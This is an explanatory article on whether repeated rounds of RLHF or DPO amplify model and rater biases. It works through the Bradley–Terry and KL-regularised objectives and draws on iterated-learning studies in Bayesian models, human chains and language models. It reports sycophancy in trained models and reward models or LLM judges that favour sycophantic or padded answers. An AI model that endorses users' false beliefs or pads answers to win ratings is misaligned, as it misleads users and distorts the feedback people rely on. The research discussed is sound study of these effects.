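# Do repeated rounds of preference training amplify the biases of models and raters?

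## Preference training in rounds and the biases it might amplify

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model, in which developers adjust the model toward answers that raters prefer. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection, and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate examples of good answers. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters may be people, a second model that predicts people's ratings, or a language model acting as a judge.

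Developers often repeat preference training over several rounds. The model writes answers, the raters rank them, training updates the model, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round. This loop resembles iterated learning, in which each learner learns from data that the previous learner produced. After a long chain of learners, the output can reflect the learners' own biases more than the data the first learner received. If repeated preference training works the same way, small biases in a model or its raters could grow from round to round. Sycophancy (roughly, telling users what they want to hear) and answer length are good test cases because researchers have documented both behaviours in trained models and in the systems that rate them.

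### One round, step by step

A round starts from a model that can already answer questions, called the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model viewed as a probability distribution. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. In the usual sequence, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a rater marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because they are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts.

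Training needs a score for any answer the policy might write, including the many that no rater will ever see. So the next step is to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number $r(x,y)$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 ties these numbers to the ratings:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

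Then the developer updates the policy to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in the standard set-up is the initial policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. A larger penalty weight $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Without the penalty, the policy could shift towards kinds of answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse into repeating a few high-scoring ones.

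This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy under the objective. Its probability for an answer is the reference model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, divided by $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of those products over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

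A made-up example shows how strongly the outcome depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistaken claim 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher. The optimal policy then agrees about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 65% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. A one-point difference corresponds to a rater who picks the agreeing answer 73% of the time, so a single round of training can turn a moderate preference in the ratings into nearly universal behavior in the model.

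In practice, the penalty limits change to varying degrees. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a weight of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Weights from different papers are not directly comparable, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight $\beta$ by ten, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The meaning of $\beta$ also varies between papers. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and in Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger value means more change.

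Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula above to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the probability of each rating now depends only on the policy and the reference model. Training can therefore adjust the policy directly. Write $h(y)$ for the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. DPO then minimises

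$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over the rated pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Each update raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. There is still a reward in DPO, but it sits inside the ratio of policy to reference model, and a bias in the ratings can enter there as easily as it enters a separate network.

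### Repeating the round

There are good reasons to repeat preference training, whatever it does to biases. A reward model learns from answers that the initial policy wrote, so as training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike those in its data. Bai and colleagues found that its scores were less reliable at the high end. They proposed iterated online RLHF, which collects comparisons on the trained policy's answers, adds them to the old ones, trains new reward models and policies, and repeats. In a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose training data included answers from later rounds. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite the Claude and Llama 2 projects as evidence that the approach improves models, and offer a recipe for open-source developers.

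From the second round on, raters compare answers from a policy that has already been through preference training. If the first round made answers longer, the raters may now be choosing mostly between long answers and longer ones. RLHF also narrows the range of a policy's answers. Bai and colleagues worried about this loss of variety and partly offset it by collecting comparisons from several versions of the model at once.

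Developers also have to decide what each round inherits. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, lay out the options:

- For the ratings, the new reward model can learn from the latest batch only, from all batches so far, or from a sample that keeps the total constant.
- For the reward, the policy can train against the newest reward model or against a combination of all of them.
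- For the starting weights, a round can begin again from the initial policy, continue from the last policy, or start somewhere in between.

Methods differ in which weights they start each round from. Bai and colleagues trained a new model each time, while *DRIFT* (2025), a method for learning from users' expressions of dissatisfaction, runs DPO from the previous round's checkpoint.

Developers also choose a reference model, which is easy to confuse with the starting weights because the same model often serves as both. The starting weights are where optimisation begins, and they would not affect the result if optimisation were perfect. The reference model is part of the objective, so the optimal policy depends on it. A fixed reference model remains the initial policy in every round, while a moving one changes after each round, so the penalty no longer measures the policy's total distance from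 the initial policy.

### Where a bias can come from

Sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues define it, is a model's tendency to side with a belief that the user has expressed or hinted at, even against the facts or sound judgment. To measure it they take a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}$ in which the user signals a false belief, and average how strongly the policy's answers endorse that belief:

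$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\right]$$

where $A(x,y)$ runs from 0, no endorsement, to 1, full endorsement. Agreeing with a user who is right does not count. Some researchers use the word more widely, for excessive praise or uncritical emotional support where no fact is at stake, so two papers that both report on sycophancy may have measured different things.

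*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes length bias as a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing of substance. One of its examples pads a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise with phrases like "muscular fortification" while the content stays much the same. Length alone is a poor measure of this bias, since a longer answer is sometimes more complete.

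Either behaviour can have three sources. The first is the model prior, meaning what the model tends to produce or learn before the round's ratings have any effect. It appears as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the solution above, at least in the first round. The second is the rater prior, a rater's tendency to prefer some feature apart from the quality of the answer. For instance, a rater may find an answer that agrees with the user kinder, or may share the user's mistake. The third is the reward model's own learning, which may weight a feature more heavily than the ratings justify, or weight it in the opposite direction.

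Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the choices of reward models with the majority choice of three people, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, vagueness or sycophancy. Across five features, the feature's presence correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' (+0.36). The reward models picked the wordier answer about 60% of the time. For length, a difference between these people and those who supplied the training preferences does not seem to explain the gap, because the human correlation was about the same in both groups. On sycophancy, the reward models were close to people, but language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of cases, against about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with a language model therefore changes the raters' prior leanings as well as the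 cost. The human sample was small, at 100 pairs per feature.

The direction of a bias can also flip. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong one. An older reward model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage wordiness, penalised it and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long right one. All five were still sycophantic. On questions that a reward model got right without a user's suggestion, it favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

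The sources of bias overlap because developers usually build a reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two families of openly available language models, Llama and Gemma, using identical ratings and settings. The Llama versions favored words for individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions favored words for love and friendship, as the underlying language models already did. The gap narrowed with training, but offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A language model's existing biases can therefore affect a single round in two ways, through the reference model and through the reward.

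Reducing one bias can also change others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an added penalty on length. Its answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. An experiment that tracks only length over several rounds could miss such changes.

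### Convergence, exaggeration and drift

People who write about these loops often say that a bias "amplifies", but they don't all mean the same thing. Suppose a learner's own prior would have it agree with users 30% of the time, and a chain of such learners starts from data with 10% agreement. If agreement rises to 30% and settles there, the chain has converged on the prior. If it ends at 80%, the chain has exaggerated the prior. If we know only that agreement rose from 10% to 14% to 19% over successive rounds, we can call that drift, but it could lead to either outcome. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses a theorem about convergence to the prior to argue that self-training amplifies prior biases. That is fair if the comparison is with the starting data, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the model ends up more biased than its prior.

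A rise in a single round is even weaker evidence that repeated rounds amplify a bias. With a fixed reference model, an unchanged reward and the same $\beta$, the optimal policy is the same in round two as in round one. The model in the earlier example would go from 20% agreement to 40% and stay there, however many rounds followed. This changes if the reference model moves between rounds, because each round then multiplies the previous round's result. Real training can also stop short of the optimum, in which case later rounds may only complete the shift that the first round began. Even with a constant reward advantage, the size of the shift would vary between rounds. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift in a yes-or-no behaviour scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability under the reference model, so the same reward advantage moves a model much less when the behaviour is rare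 or nearly universal.

Apparent amplification may also be due to chance. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits in language models and then trained each new model on its predecessor's answers. They repeated supervised fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown, starting from the same model with the planted trait and changing only the random seed for the later cycles. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats, while a kind of superstitious optimism did not grow again in any.

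In their test for amplification, a language model scores the trait from 1 to 100, and a run counts if its score in the fourth cycle or later is at least 15 points above that of the model with the planted trait. This excludes brief early rises, but a run with a single jump followed by a plateau can still pass. Something close to that happened in DPO runs that restarted from the initial model each time. One combination of settings produced amplification, but the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. These DPO runs also had no real rater. The latest model's answer always counted as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, which creates a constant push that real raters may or may not supply.

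## Chains of human and Bayesian learners

The idea that a chain of learners ends up at the learners' own biases comes from research on language. People learn a language from others who learned it the same way, and linguists wanted to know what this repetition does to the language. In *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Griffiths and Kalish (2005) proved that, for one idealised kind of learner, the chain converges exactly on the learners' prior. The proof depends on strict conditions, and preference training breaks several of them.

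### Why the chain settles at the prior

Each learner in the model sees some data $d$, picks a hypothesis $h$ about what produced the data, and uses that hypothesis to produce new data for the next learner. In the language case, a hypothesis is a whole language and the data are utterances. All learners start with the same prior $P(h)$, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. They also know the likelihood $P(d \mid h)$, the probability that a given hypothesis would produce the data. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the data are in:

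$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}, \qquad P(d) = \sum_{h} P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

A sampling learner picks each hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior, so if a hypothesis has a posterior of 0.7, the learner picks it 70% of the time.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) suggests treating the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. The prior then reflects memory limits, experience in other areas and the tendencies of a general-purpose learning algorithm, and need not be an innate belief. This makes it a reasonable counterpart to a language model's prior, which also combines the effects of architecture, earlier data and training method.

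Each learner's choice depends on the past only through the previous learner's hypothesis, so the sequence of hypotheses is a Markov chain. The probability of moving from hypothesis $j$ to hypothesis $i$ is a sum over all the data that could pass between the two learners:

$$q_{ij} = \sum_{d} P(i \mid d)\,P(d \mid j)$$

Now suppose that at some point the learners' hypotheses follow the prior, so that a learner holds $j$ with probability $P(j)$. The next learner then holds $i$ with probability

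$$\sum_{j} q_{ij}\,P(j) = \sum_{d} P(i \mid d)\sum_{j} P(d \mid j)\,P(j) = \sum_{d} P(i \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid i)\,P(i) = P(i)$$

The first step swaps the order of the sums. The second uses the definition of $P(d)$, and the third is Bayes' rule multiplied through by $P(d)$. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add to one. So once the hypotheses follow the prior, they continue to, which makes the prior a stationary distribution of the chain.

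Convergence from any starting point also requires ergodicity, which means that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of steps and does not cycle on a fixed schedule. If two languages share no utterances and their speakers never make mistakes, the chain is not ergodic, and the first learner's language lasts forever. In an ergodic chain, the starting data eventually stop mattering because they enter only once, while the prior acts on every learner.

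The theorem is about probabilities, so a single chain need not settle on one hypothesis. If the prior gives a hypothesis 60%, a long chain of sampling learners keeps switching and holds that hypothesis about 60% of the time. The distribution of the data also converges, to what a learner would produce after drawing a hypothesis from the prior. Griffiths and Kalish point out that statisticians already used this procedure, called Gibbs sampling. It draws from a joint distribution over hypotheses and data by alternately drawing a hypothesis given the data and data given the hypothesis, as the learners in the chain do.

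### A worked example, and the speed of convergence

Take two hypotheses, A with prior 0.6 and B with prior 0.4. Each observation is either *a* or *b* and matches the true hypothesis with probability 0.8. The table gives the posterior for every possible data set of one or two observations. The last column is for a maximising learner, who always picks the most probable hypothesis.

| Data seen | Probability under A | Probability under B | Posterior for A | Maximising learner picks |
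|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.857 | A |
| *b* | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.273 | B |
| two *a* | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.960 | A |
| one of each | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.600 | A |
| two *b* | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.086 | B |

With two hypotheses, the long-run probability of A depends only on how often learners switch. In the long run, moves into A must balance moves out of it, which gives

$$\theta_A = \frac{q_{AB}}{q_{AB} + q_{BA}}$$

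where $q_{AB}$ is the probability that a learner picks A when the previous learner held B, and $q_{BA}$ is the reverse.

For sampling learners who see one observation, $q_{AB} = 0.2 \times 0.857 + 0.8 \times 0.273 = 0.390$ and $q_{BA} = 0.8 \times 0.143 + 0.2 \times 0.727 = 0.260$. The long-run probability of A is $0.390/0.650 = 0.6$. With two observations, $q_{AB} = 0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.32 \times 0.6 + 0.64 \times 0.086 = 0.285$, and the corresponding sum gives $q_{BA} = 0.190$. Learners switch less often in both directions, but the long-run probability of A is still $0.285/0.475 = 0.6$.

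The amount of data does change the speed. Each learner multiplies the remaining distance from the prior by

$$\lambda = 1 - q_{AB} - q_{BA}$$

which is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. In chains with more hypotheses, the corresponding eigenvalue also governs the speed. Here $\lambda$ is 0.35 with one observation and 0.52 with two. With ten observations it is about 0.95, so the chain needs some 13 learners to close half the gap. As Griffiths and Kalish put it in 2005, the less informative the data, the faster the chain converges. Noise in what learners produce speeds it up for the same reason, by making it easier to mistake one hypothesis for another.

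Their simulations show that a short stretch of a chain can be misleading. They used 260 miniature languages. A few were compositional, meaning that parts of a word stood for parts of its meaning, and the rest paired words with meanings arbitrarily. When each learner saw ten examples, some compositional languages dominated for hundreds of learners, yet over 10,000 learners the frequencies matched the prior. Preference training usually runs for a few rounds, with thousands of comparisons in each. Even if the theorem applied to it exactly, a model might be far from its prior when the developer stopped.

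### Learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis

Sampling from the posterior is a slightly odd way to choose a hypothesis, because a learner who wants to be right as often as possible should always pick the one with the highest posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can be seen as a form of this maximising.

In the example, maximising learners who see one observation always follow it. They switch with probability 0.2 in either direction, so the probability of A settles at $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$ and the preference for A disappears. With two observations, a learner picks B only after seeing two *b*. A learner who holds A produces two *b* with probability 0.04, so $q_{BA} = 0.04$. A learner who holds B produces at least one *a* with probability $0.04 + 0.32$, so $q_{AB} = 0.36$. The probability of A then settles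 at $0.36/0.40 = 0.9$.

The difference comes from the mixed pair, which is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the learner must rely on the prior alone. Sampling learners who see a mixed pair pick A 60% of the time, while maximising learners always pick it. With maximising learners, any prior for A from just over 0.5 up to about 0.94 gives the same long-run figure of 0.9. Someone who saw only the end of such a chain could tell which hypothesis the learners preferred, but would know very little about how strongly they preferred it.

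In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found this exaggeration in a richer model. The result is better known from their 2007 journal article. A language in their model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, and it is fully regular if all four meanings share a class. The prior leaned slightly towards regularity, making any one fully regular language about 1.7 times as probable as any one fully irregular language. Only four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, and together they had about 2% of the prior probability. In chains of maximising learners, these four languages ended up with 58% of the probability when each learner saw ten examples, 70% with six examples and 84% with three.

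Less data led to more exaggeration there, because small samples produce more ties, which the prior then breaks. The two-hypothesis example shows that this is not a general rule. Its maximising chain ends at 0.5 with one observation, 0.9 with two, 0.5 with three and 0.87 with four, because only an even number of observations can produce a tie. Maximising can therefore exaggerate a prior or erase its effect, depending on how often the data are ambiguous.

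### Chains of people

Neither kind of learner necessarily resembles a person, so psychologists built chains from human participants. In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky chose a task in which people's bias was already known. On each trial, a participant saw a horizontal bar and set the height of a vertical bar to match a hidden rule relating the two lengths. Earlier studies had found that people most readily learn rules in which the vertical bar's height increases linearly with the horizontal bar's length. Each participant completed 50 training trials with feedback and then 50 test trials without it, and the test answers became the next participant's training data.

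The experiment had 288 participants in 32 chains of nine. Eight chains started from a rising line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairs. By the end, 28 of the 32 had reached the rising line, usually within a few participants. The other four ended at a falling line, and three of those had started from one. Of the 24 chains that started elsewhere, 20 moved to the rising line.

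That is good evidence that the starting data lose their influence, but weaker evidence that the chains converge to the prior rather than exaggerate it. Nobody had measured how strongly people favour the rising line, and a chain of maximising learners with a mild preference for it could have produced much the same result.

In *An experiment in iterated function learning*, Ferdinand and Zuidema repeated the study online with eight chains that all started from random pairs. Five reached the rising line, after 2.4 participants on average, and the other three had not clearly converged on anything. Some of these chains may have been too short, since only 32 people were spread over the eight. Some participants hedged by giving answers that fitted two rules at once, which could be a sign of sampling, but Ferdinand and Zuidema could not tell whether people were sampling from every possible rule or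 only from their current favourites.

Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) came closer to measuring the prior itself in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*. They showed people drawings of amoebae whose nuclei varied in shape, colour and size, giving eight possible kinds. A "species" was any set of four kinds. Participants saw two members of a species and chose the full set from the 15 that were consistent with them. The computer then drew two members from the chosen set for a later trial, so each participant's own choices formed a ten-step chain.

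The researchers sorted the possible sets into six types and estimated a prior over the types from people's choices. The simplest type, in which a single feature decides membership (such as all the round nuclei), received 69% of the prior. The next simplest, with two features, received 14%. Whatever type a chain started from, the choices moved towards these proportions, and the correlation between the Bayesian model's predictions and the observed frequencies was 0.997. In a second experiment, people saw three members instead of two, which left only five sets to choose from. The estimated prior barely changed, with 65% for the simplest type. The chains converged more slowly, as the theory predicts for more informative data, and had not finished converging after ten steps.

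The very high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers estimated the prior from the same choices that the model then predicted. They also excluded 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment because their answers looked random. The agreement between the two experiments is more persuasive. Changing the amount of data changed how fast the chains converged but barely changed where they appeared to end up, as expected of sampling learners.

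### Several teachers, and learners who differ

In all these chains, each learner has one teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, let sampling learners take each example from a different, randomly chosen member of the previous generation. The two languages had priors of 0.6 and 0.4, and speakers made errors 5% of the time. When learners had one teacher each, the share of the language favoured by the prior went to 60%, as the theorem predicts. When they took three examples from separate teachers, almost the whole population ended up with the same language. The favoured language ended with 98% of the population if it started with more than about 45%, and otherwise the other language became dominant.

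This happens because Smith's learners wrongly assume that all their examples come from a single speaker. Suppose a learner hears two examples of the first language and one of the second. A single speaker of the first language is 19 times as likely to produce that mixture as a single speaker of the second, so the learner picks the first language about 97% of the time, even though it made up only two thirds of the examples. Whichever language is ahead therefore gains ground in every generation. More data makes this worse, the reverse of what Dowman and colleagues found for maximising learners. Smith adds that learners who knew that their examples came from several people might restore the original result.

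Differences between the learners' priors also matter. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated a chain of learners who each heard ten sentences, estimated how often a grammatical rule applied, and produced ten sentences for the next learner. Half of the learners had a weak prior centred on 67%, which carried as much weight as three observed sentences. The other half had a strong prior centred on 9%, which carried as much weight as eleven. The average of the two priors is 38%, but the chain settled at 27%, closer to the strong prior.

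The arithmetic behind this is simple. A learner whose prior is worth $m$ sentences and who hears $n$ real ones gives the prior a weight of $m/(m+n)$. For the weakly biased learners that is 3/13, or 23%, and for the strongly biased ones 11/21, or 52%. The chain settles at the average of the two priors, weighted by these figures:

$$\frac{0.23 \times 0.67 + 0.52 \times 0.09}{0.23 + 0.52} \approx 0.27$$

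Learners with strong priors move the chain towards their own preferences because what they hear changes their minds less, and even a small minority of them can shift the population. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had no preference and 5% had a very strong prior in favour of the rule. The population ended up following the rule nearly 80% of the time, and almost always when the learners maximised.

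Identical learners can also miss their prior if they misjudge their evidence. Navarro and colleagues describe jurors who have all heard the same trial and vote in turn, each able to see the previous vote. Left alone, each would side with the plaintiff with probability 0.6. But they treat the previous vote as fresh evidence that is right 90% of the time, when it rests on the same trial they have just heard. A juror who sees a vote for the plaintiff switches to the defendant with probability

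$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.6} = 0.07$$

while one who sees a vote for the defendant switches the other way with probability 0.14. Over a long chain the plaintiff gets about 67% of the votes. The shared opinion grows because each juror counts it twice.

A policy and a reward model built from similar language models may run the same risk, since the reward model could rate an agreeable answer highly partly because it shares the bias that led the policy to write it.

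### Outside data and growing training sets

The theorem also assumes that nothing except the previous learner's output tells a learner which hypothesis is right. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, question this for language, since people use words to talk about things they can see. If a language carries assumptions about which things are common, then seeing the things is itself evidence about the language. Write $x$ for what a learner sees in the world and $Q(x)$ for how often the world produces it. Perfors and Navarro show that the chain then settles near

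$$\pi(h) \approx \sum_{x} P(h \mid x)\,Q(x)$$

This is the average posterior of a learner who has observed the world but heard no one speak. The result is approximate and requires each learner to see fairly representative data.

To test the idea, they had people learn invented words for 36 squares of varying size and shade. In one condition the sizes fell into two clear groups, in another the shades did, and in a third neither did. Each condition had two chains of 20 people. Where the sizes were clustered, the final words divided the squares mainly by size, and where the shades were clustered, mainly by shade. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the final words scored about 0.7 for the expected division and below 0.1 for the other. The pattern held in all four chains for which there was a clear prediction, though six chains in total is a small sample.

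In the two-hypothesis example, suppose each sampling learner sees one observation from the previous learner and one from the world, and the world produces *b* 80% of the time, as B predicts. Someone who saw only the world's observation would pick B with probability $0.8 \times 0.727 + 0.2 \times 0.143 = 0.61$. In the full chain, the probability of B settles at just under 0.60, compared with 0.40 when learners see nothing from the world. Even the thousandth learner is therefore no more likely to pick B than someone who saw a single observation from the world.

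*Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009) examines whether knowledge can build up along a chain. According to Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, they claim that accumulation requires people to communicate their beliefs about hypotheses. This would help in the example because, if each learner passed on the full posterior and the next used it as a prior, the world's observations would add up and the probability of B would approach 1. Bryson objects that communicating beliefs cannot be strictly necessary, because then nobody could explain how people acquired the ability to do it.

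The theorem requires every learner to start from the same prior and inherit only data. A policy that starts each training round from the initial weights comes fairly close to this, but one that continues from the previous round's weights inherits something more like a belief, so both evidence and mistakes can build up from round to round.

A chain can also preserve its starting point without any outside data, if the training sets keep growing. With a fixed amount of data, each learner has some constant chance of picking the wrong hypothesis, and over a long enough chain those chances add up until the original is lost. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that very slow growth is enough to prevent this. The chance of an error falls exponentially with the size of the training set, so if the sizes grow with the logarithm of the learner's position $t$, the errors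 of an infinite chain still add up to a small number. For $n$ hypotheses, their sufficient size is

$$m_t = \frac{4}{\mathsf{d}^2}\,\ln\frac{n\,t}{\varepsilon\,p}$$

where $p$ is the prior probability of the original hypothesis, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated chance of losing it, and $\mathsf{d}$ measures how different its data look from those of its nearest rival. To keep B alive in the example with 95% probability, the first learner needs about 51 observations, the tenth 77 and the thousandth 128. An unlikely hypothesis needs larger training sets, but not dramatically larger, because its prior enters only through the logarithm.

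### Adding a selection step

In every round of preference training, someone judges what the model produces. None of the chains so far includes this step, which is the most important gap between the convergence theorem and practice. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* separates two kinds of forces in cultural evolution: those that affect whom people learn from, which work like natural selection, and those that affect how information changes as it is passed on, which work like mutation. The convergence theorem covers only the forces that work like mutation.

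Griffiths and Kalish include selection briefly, in a version of their model for large populations. Each hypothesis $j$ gets a fitness $f_j$, which sets how often learners take their data from someone who holds it. The shares $p_i$ of the population stop changing when

$$\sum_{j} q_{ij}\,f_j\,p_j = \phi\,p_i, \qquad \phi = \sum_{k} f_k\,p_k$$

When fitness is equal, this reduces to the earlier condition, and sampling learners settle at the prior. Griffiths and Kalish solve only that case, but the two-hypothesis example is small enough to solve with unequal fitness too. Suppose learners are twice as likely to learn from someone who holds B, the hypothesis the prior disfavours.

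| Observations per learner | Share of B without selection | Share of B with selection for B | Share of A with selection for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 49% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% | 96% |

The amount of data determines whether the prior or selection has more influence here, although it had no effect on where sampling learners ended up. With one observation, learners misread each other so often that the prior keeps pulling the population back, and selection only shifts the balance. With ten, they copy accurately enough for the selective advantage to compound over generations, and the prior hardly matters. Preference training uses large training sets, so it is nearer the second row of the table, which suggests that a rater's consistent leaning could outweigh the model's own.

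Experiments with people also show that a simple filter can change the outcome. Navarro and colleagues observe that chains of people learning an invented language need some pressure to keep meanings distinct, or the same word comes to stand for many things. Perfors and Navarro used no filter, and the number of words dropped sharply early in their chains. In 2008, Kirby, Cornish and Smith ran chains with and without such a pressure, in which people learned made-up words for moving coloured shapes. Without a filter, the vocabulary shrank until single words covered whole groups of pictures. In a second set of chains, the experimenters removed items from each training set so that no word appeared with more than one picture. These participants did not know about the filter and had no reason to bring different biases from those in the first set, but their languages developed words built from reusable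 parts, each standing for a feature such as colour or movement.

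## Language models that learn from their own examples

Language models can also form chains, in which one model writes examples, a second copy reads them or trains on them, and its own examples go to a third. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of such chains in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. Their theory includes the selection step missing from the convergence theorem, and they think it describes, at least roughly, many methods in which models train on their own output, including repeated rounds of DPO.

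### A theory with a selection step

Each generation in Ren and colleagues' framework has three phases. In the imitation phase, a new learner with prior $P_0(h)$ updates on its predecessor's examples to form a posterior. In the interaction phase, which is the selection step, a task or a judge rules out some hypotheses and leaves a permitted set $\mathcal{H}_{\text{eff}}$. In the transmission phase, the learner takes the most probable hypothesis in that set and generates examples from it for the next learner. Their main proposition is that, after enough generations, all the probability is on one hypothesis, which is a local maximum of the prior within $\mathcal{H}_{\text{eff}}$.

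They illustrate this with simulated learners who name four objects (a circle and a box, each in blue and red) using four two-digit codes. Of the 256 possible naming systems, simpler ones have a higher prior probability. The simplest gives every object the same name, and it became dominant when there was no selection step. Adding a game in which a partner had to identify objects by name selected against ambiguous systems. The chain of learners then ended with a systematic code, with one digit for colour and one for shape, whether it started from arbitrary names or from a single name for everything.

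This chain exaggerates the prior instead of matching it, because every learner in the proof is a maximising learner. Given $m$ examples, such a learner picks the hypothesis with the highest sum of log prior and log likelihood. Ren and colleagues replace the likelihood part with its expected value under the previous learner's hypothesis $h'$, which is reasonable when $m$ is large. The learner then prefers a rival $h$ to $h'$ only if

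$$\log\frac{P_0(h)}{P_0(h')} > m\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h')\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

The left side is the rival hypothesis's advantage in the prior. The right side is the number of examples multiplied by a measure of how different the two hypotheses' data look. Each move therefore takes the chain to a hypothesis with a higher prior, and the moves continue until no rival's advantage is larger than the right side.

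Under the inequality, a chain can also get stuck. In the earlier example with two hypotheses, A's advantage is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, which is less than the divergence of 0.83 per observation, so a chain that started at B would stay there forever, even with one observation per learner. The exact calculation gave a different answer because small samples sometimes mislead a learner, in both directions. The proposition therefore describes small samples poorly, and with large samples the chain may stop at a minor peak. If the hypotheses vary smoothly, as average answer length does, the chain can nearly always move to a slightly better neighbour, but the steps shrink roughly in proportion to $1/m$.

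Ren and colleagues apply this to language models through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. They argue that a model continuing such a prompt in effect picks the most probable hypothesis and writes from it. Their proof assumes so many examples that every other hypothesis fits too badly to matter. With that many examples, the prior hardly matters either, so the model maximises but its biases grow slowly. With a handful of examples, only experiments can show whether a model samples or maximises.

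### Guessing rules and inventing acronyms

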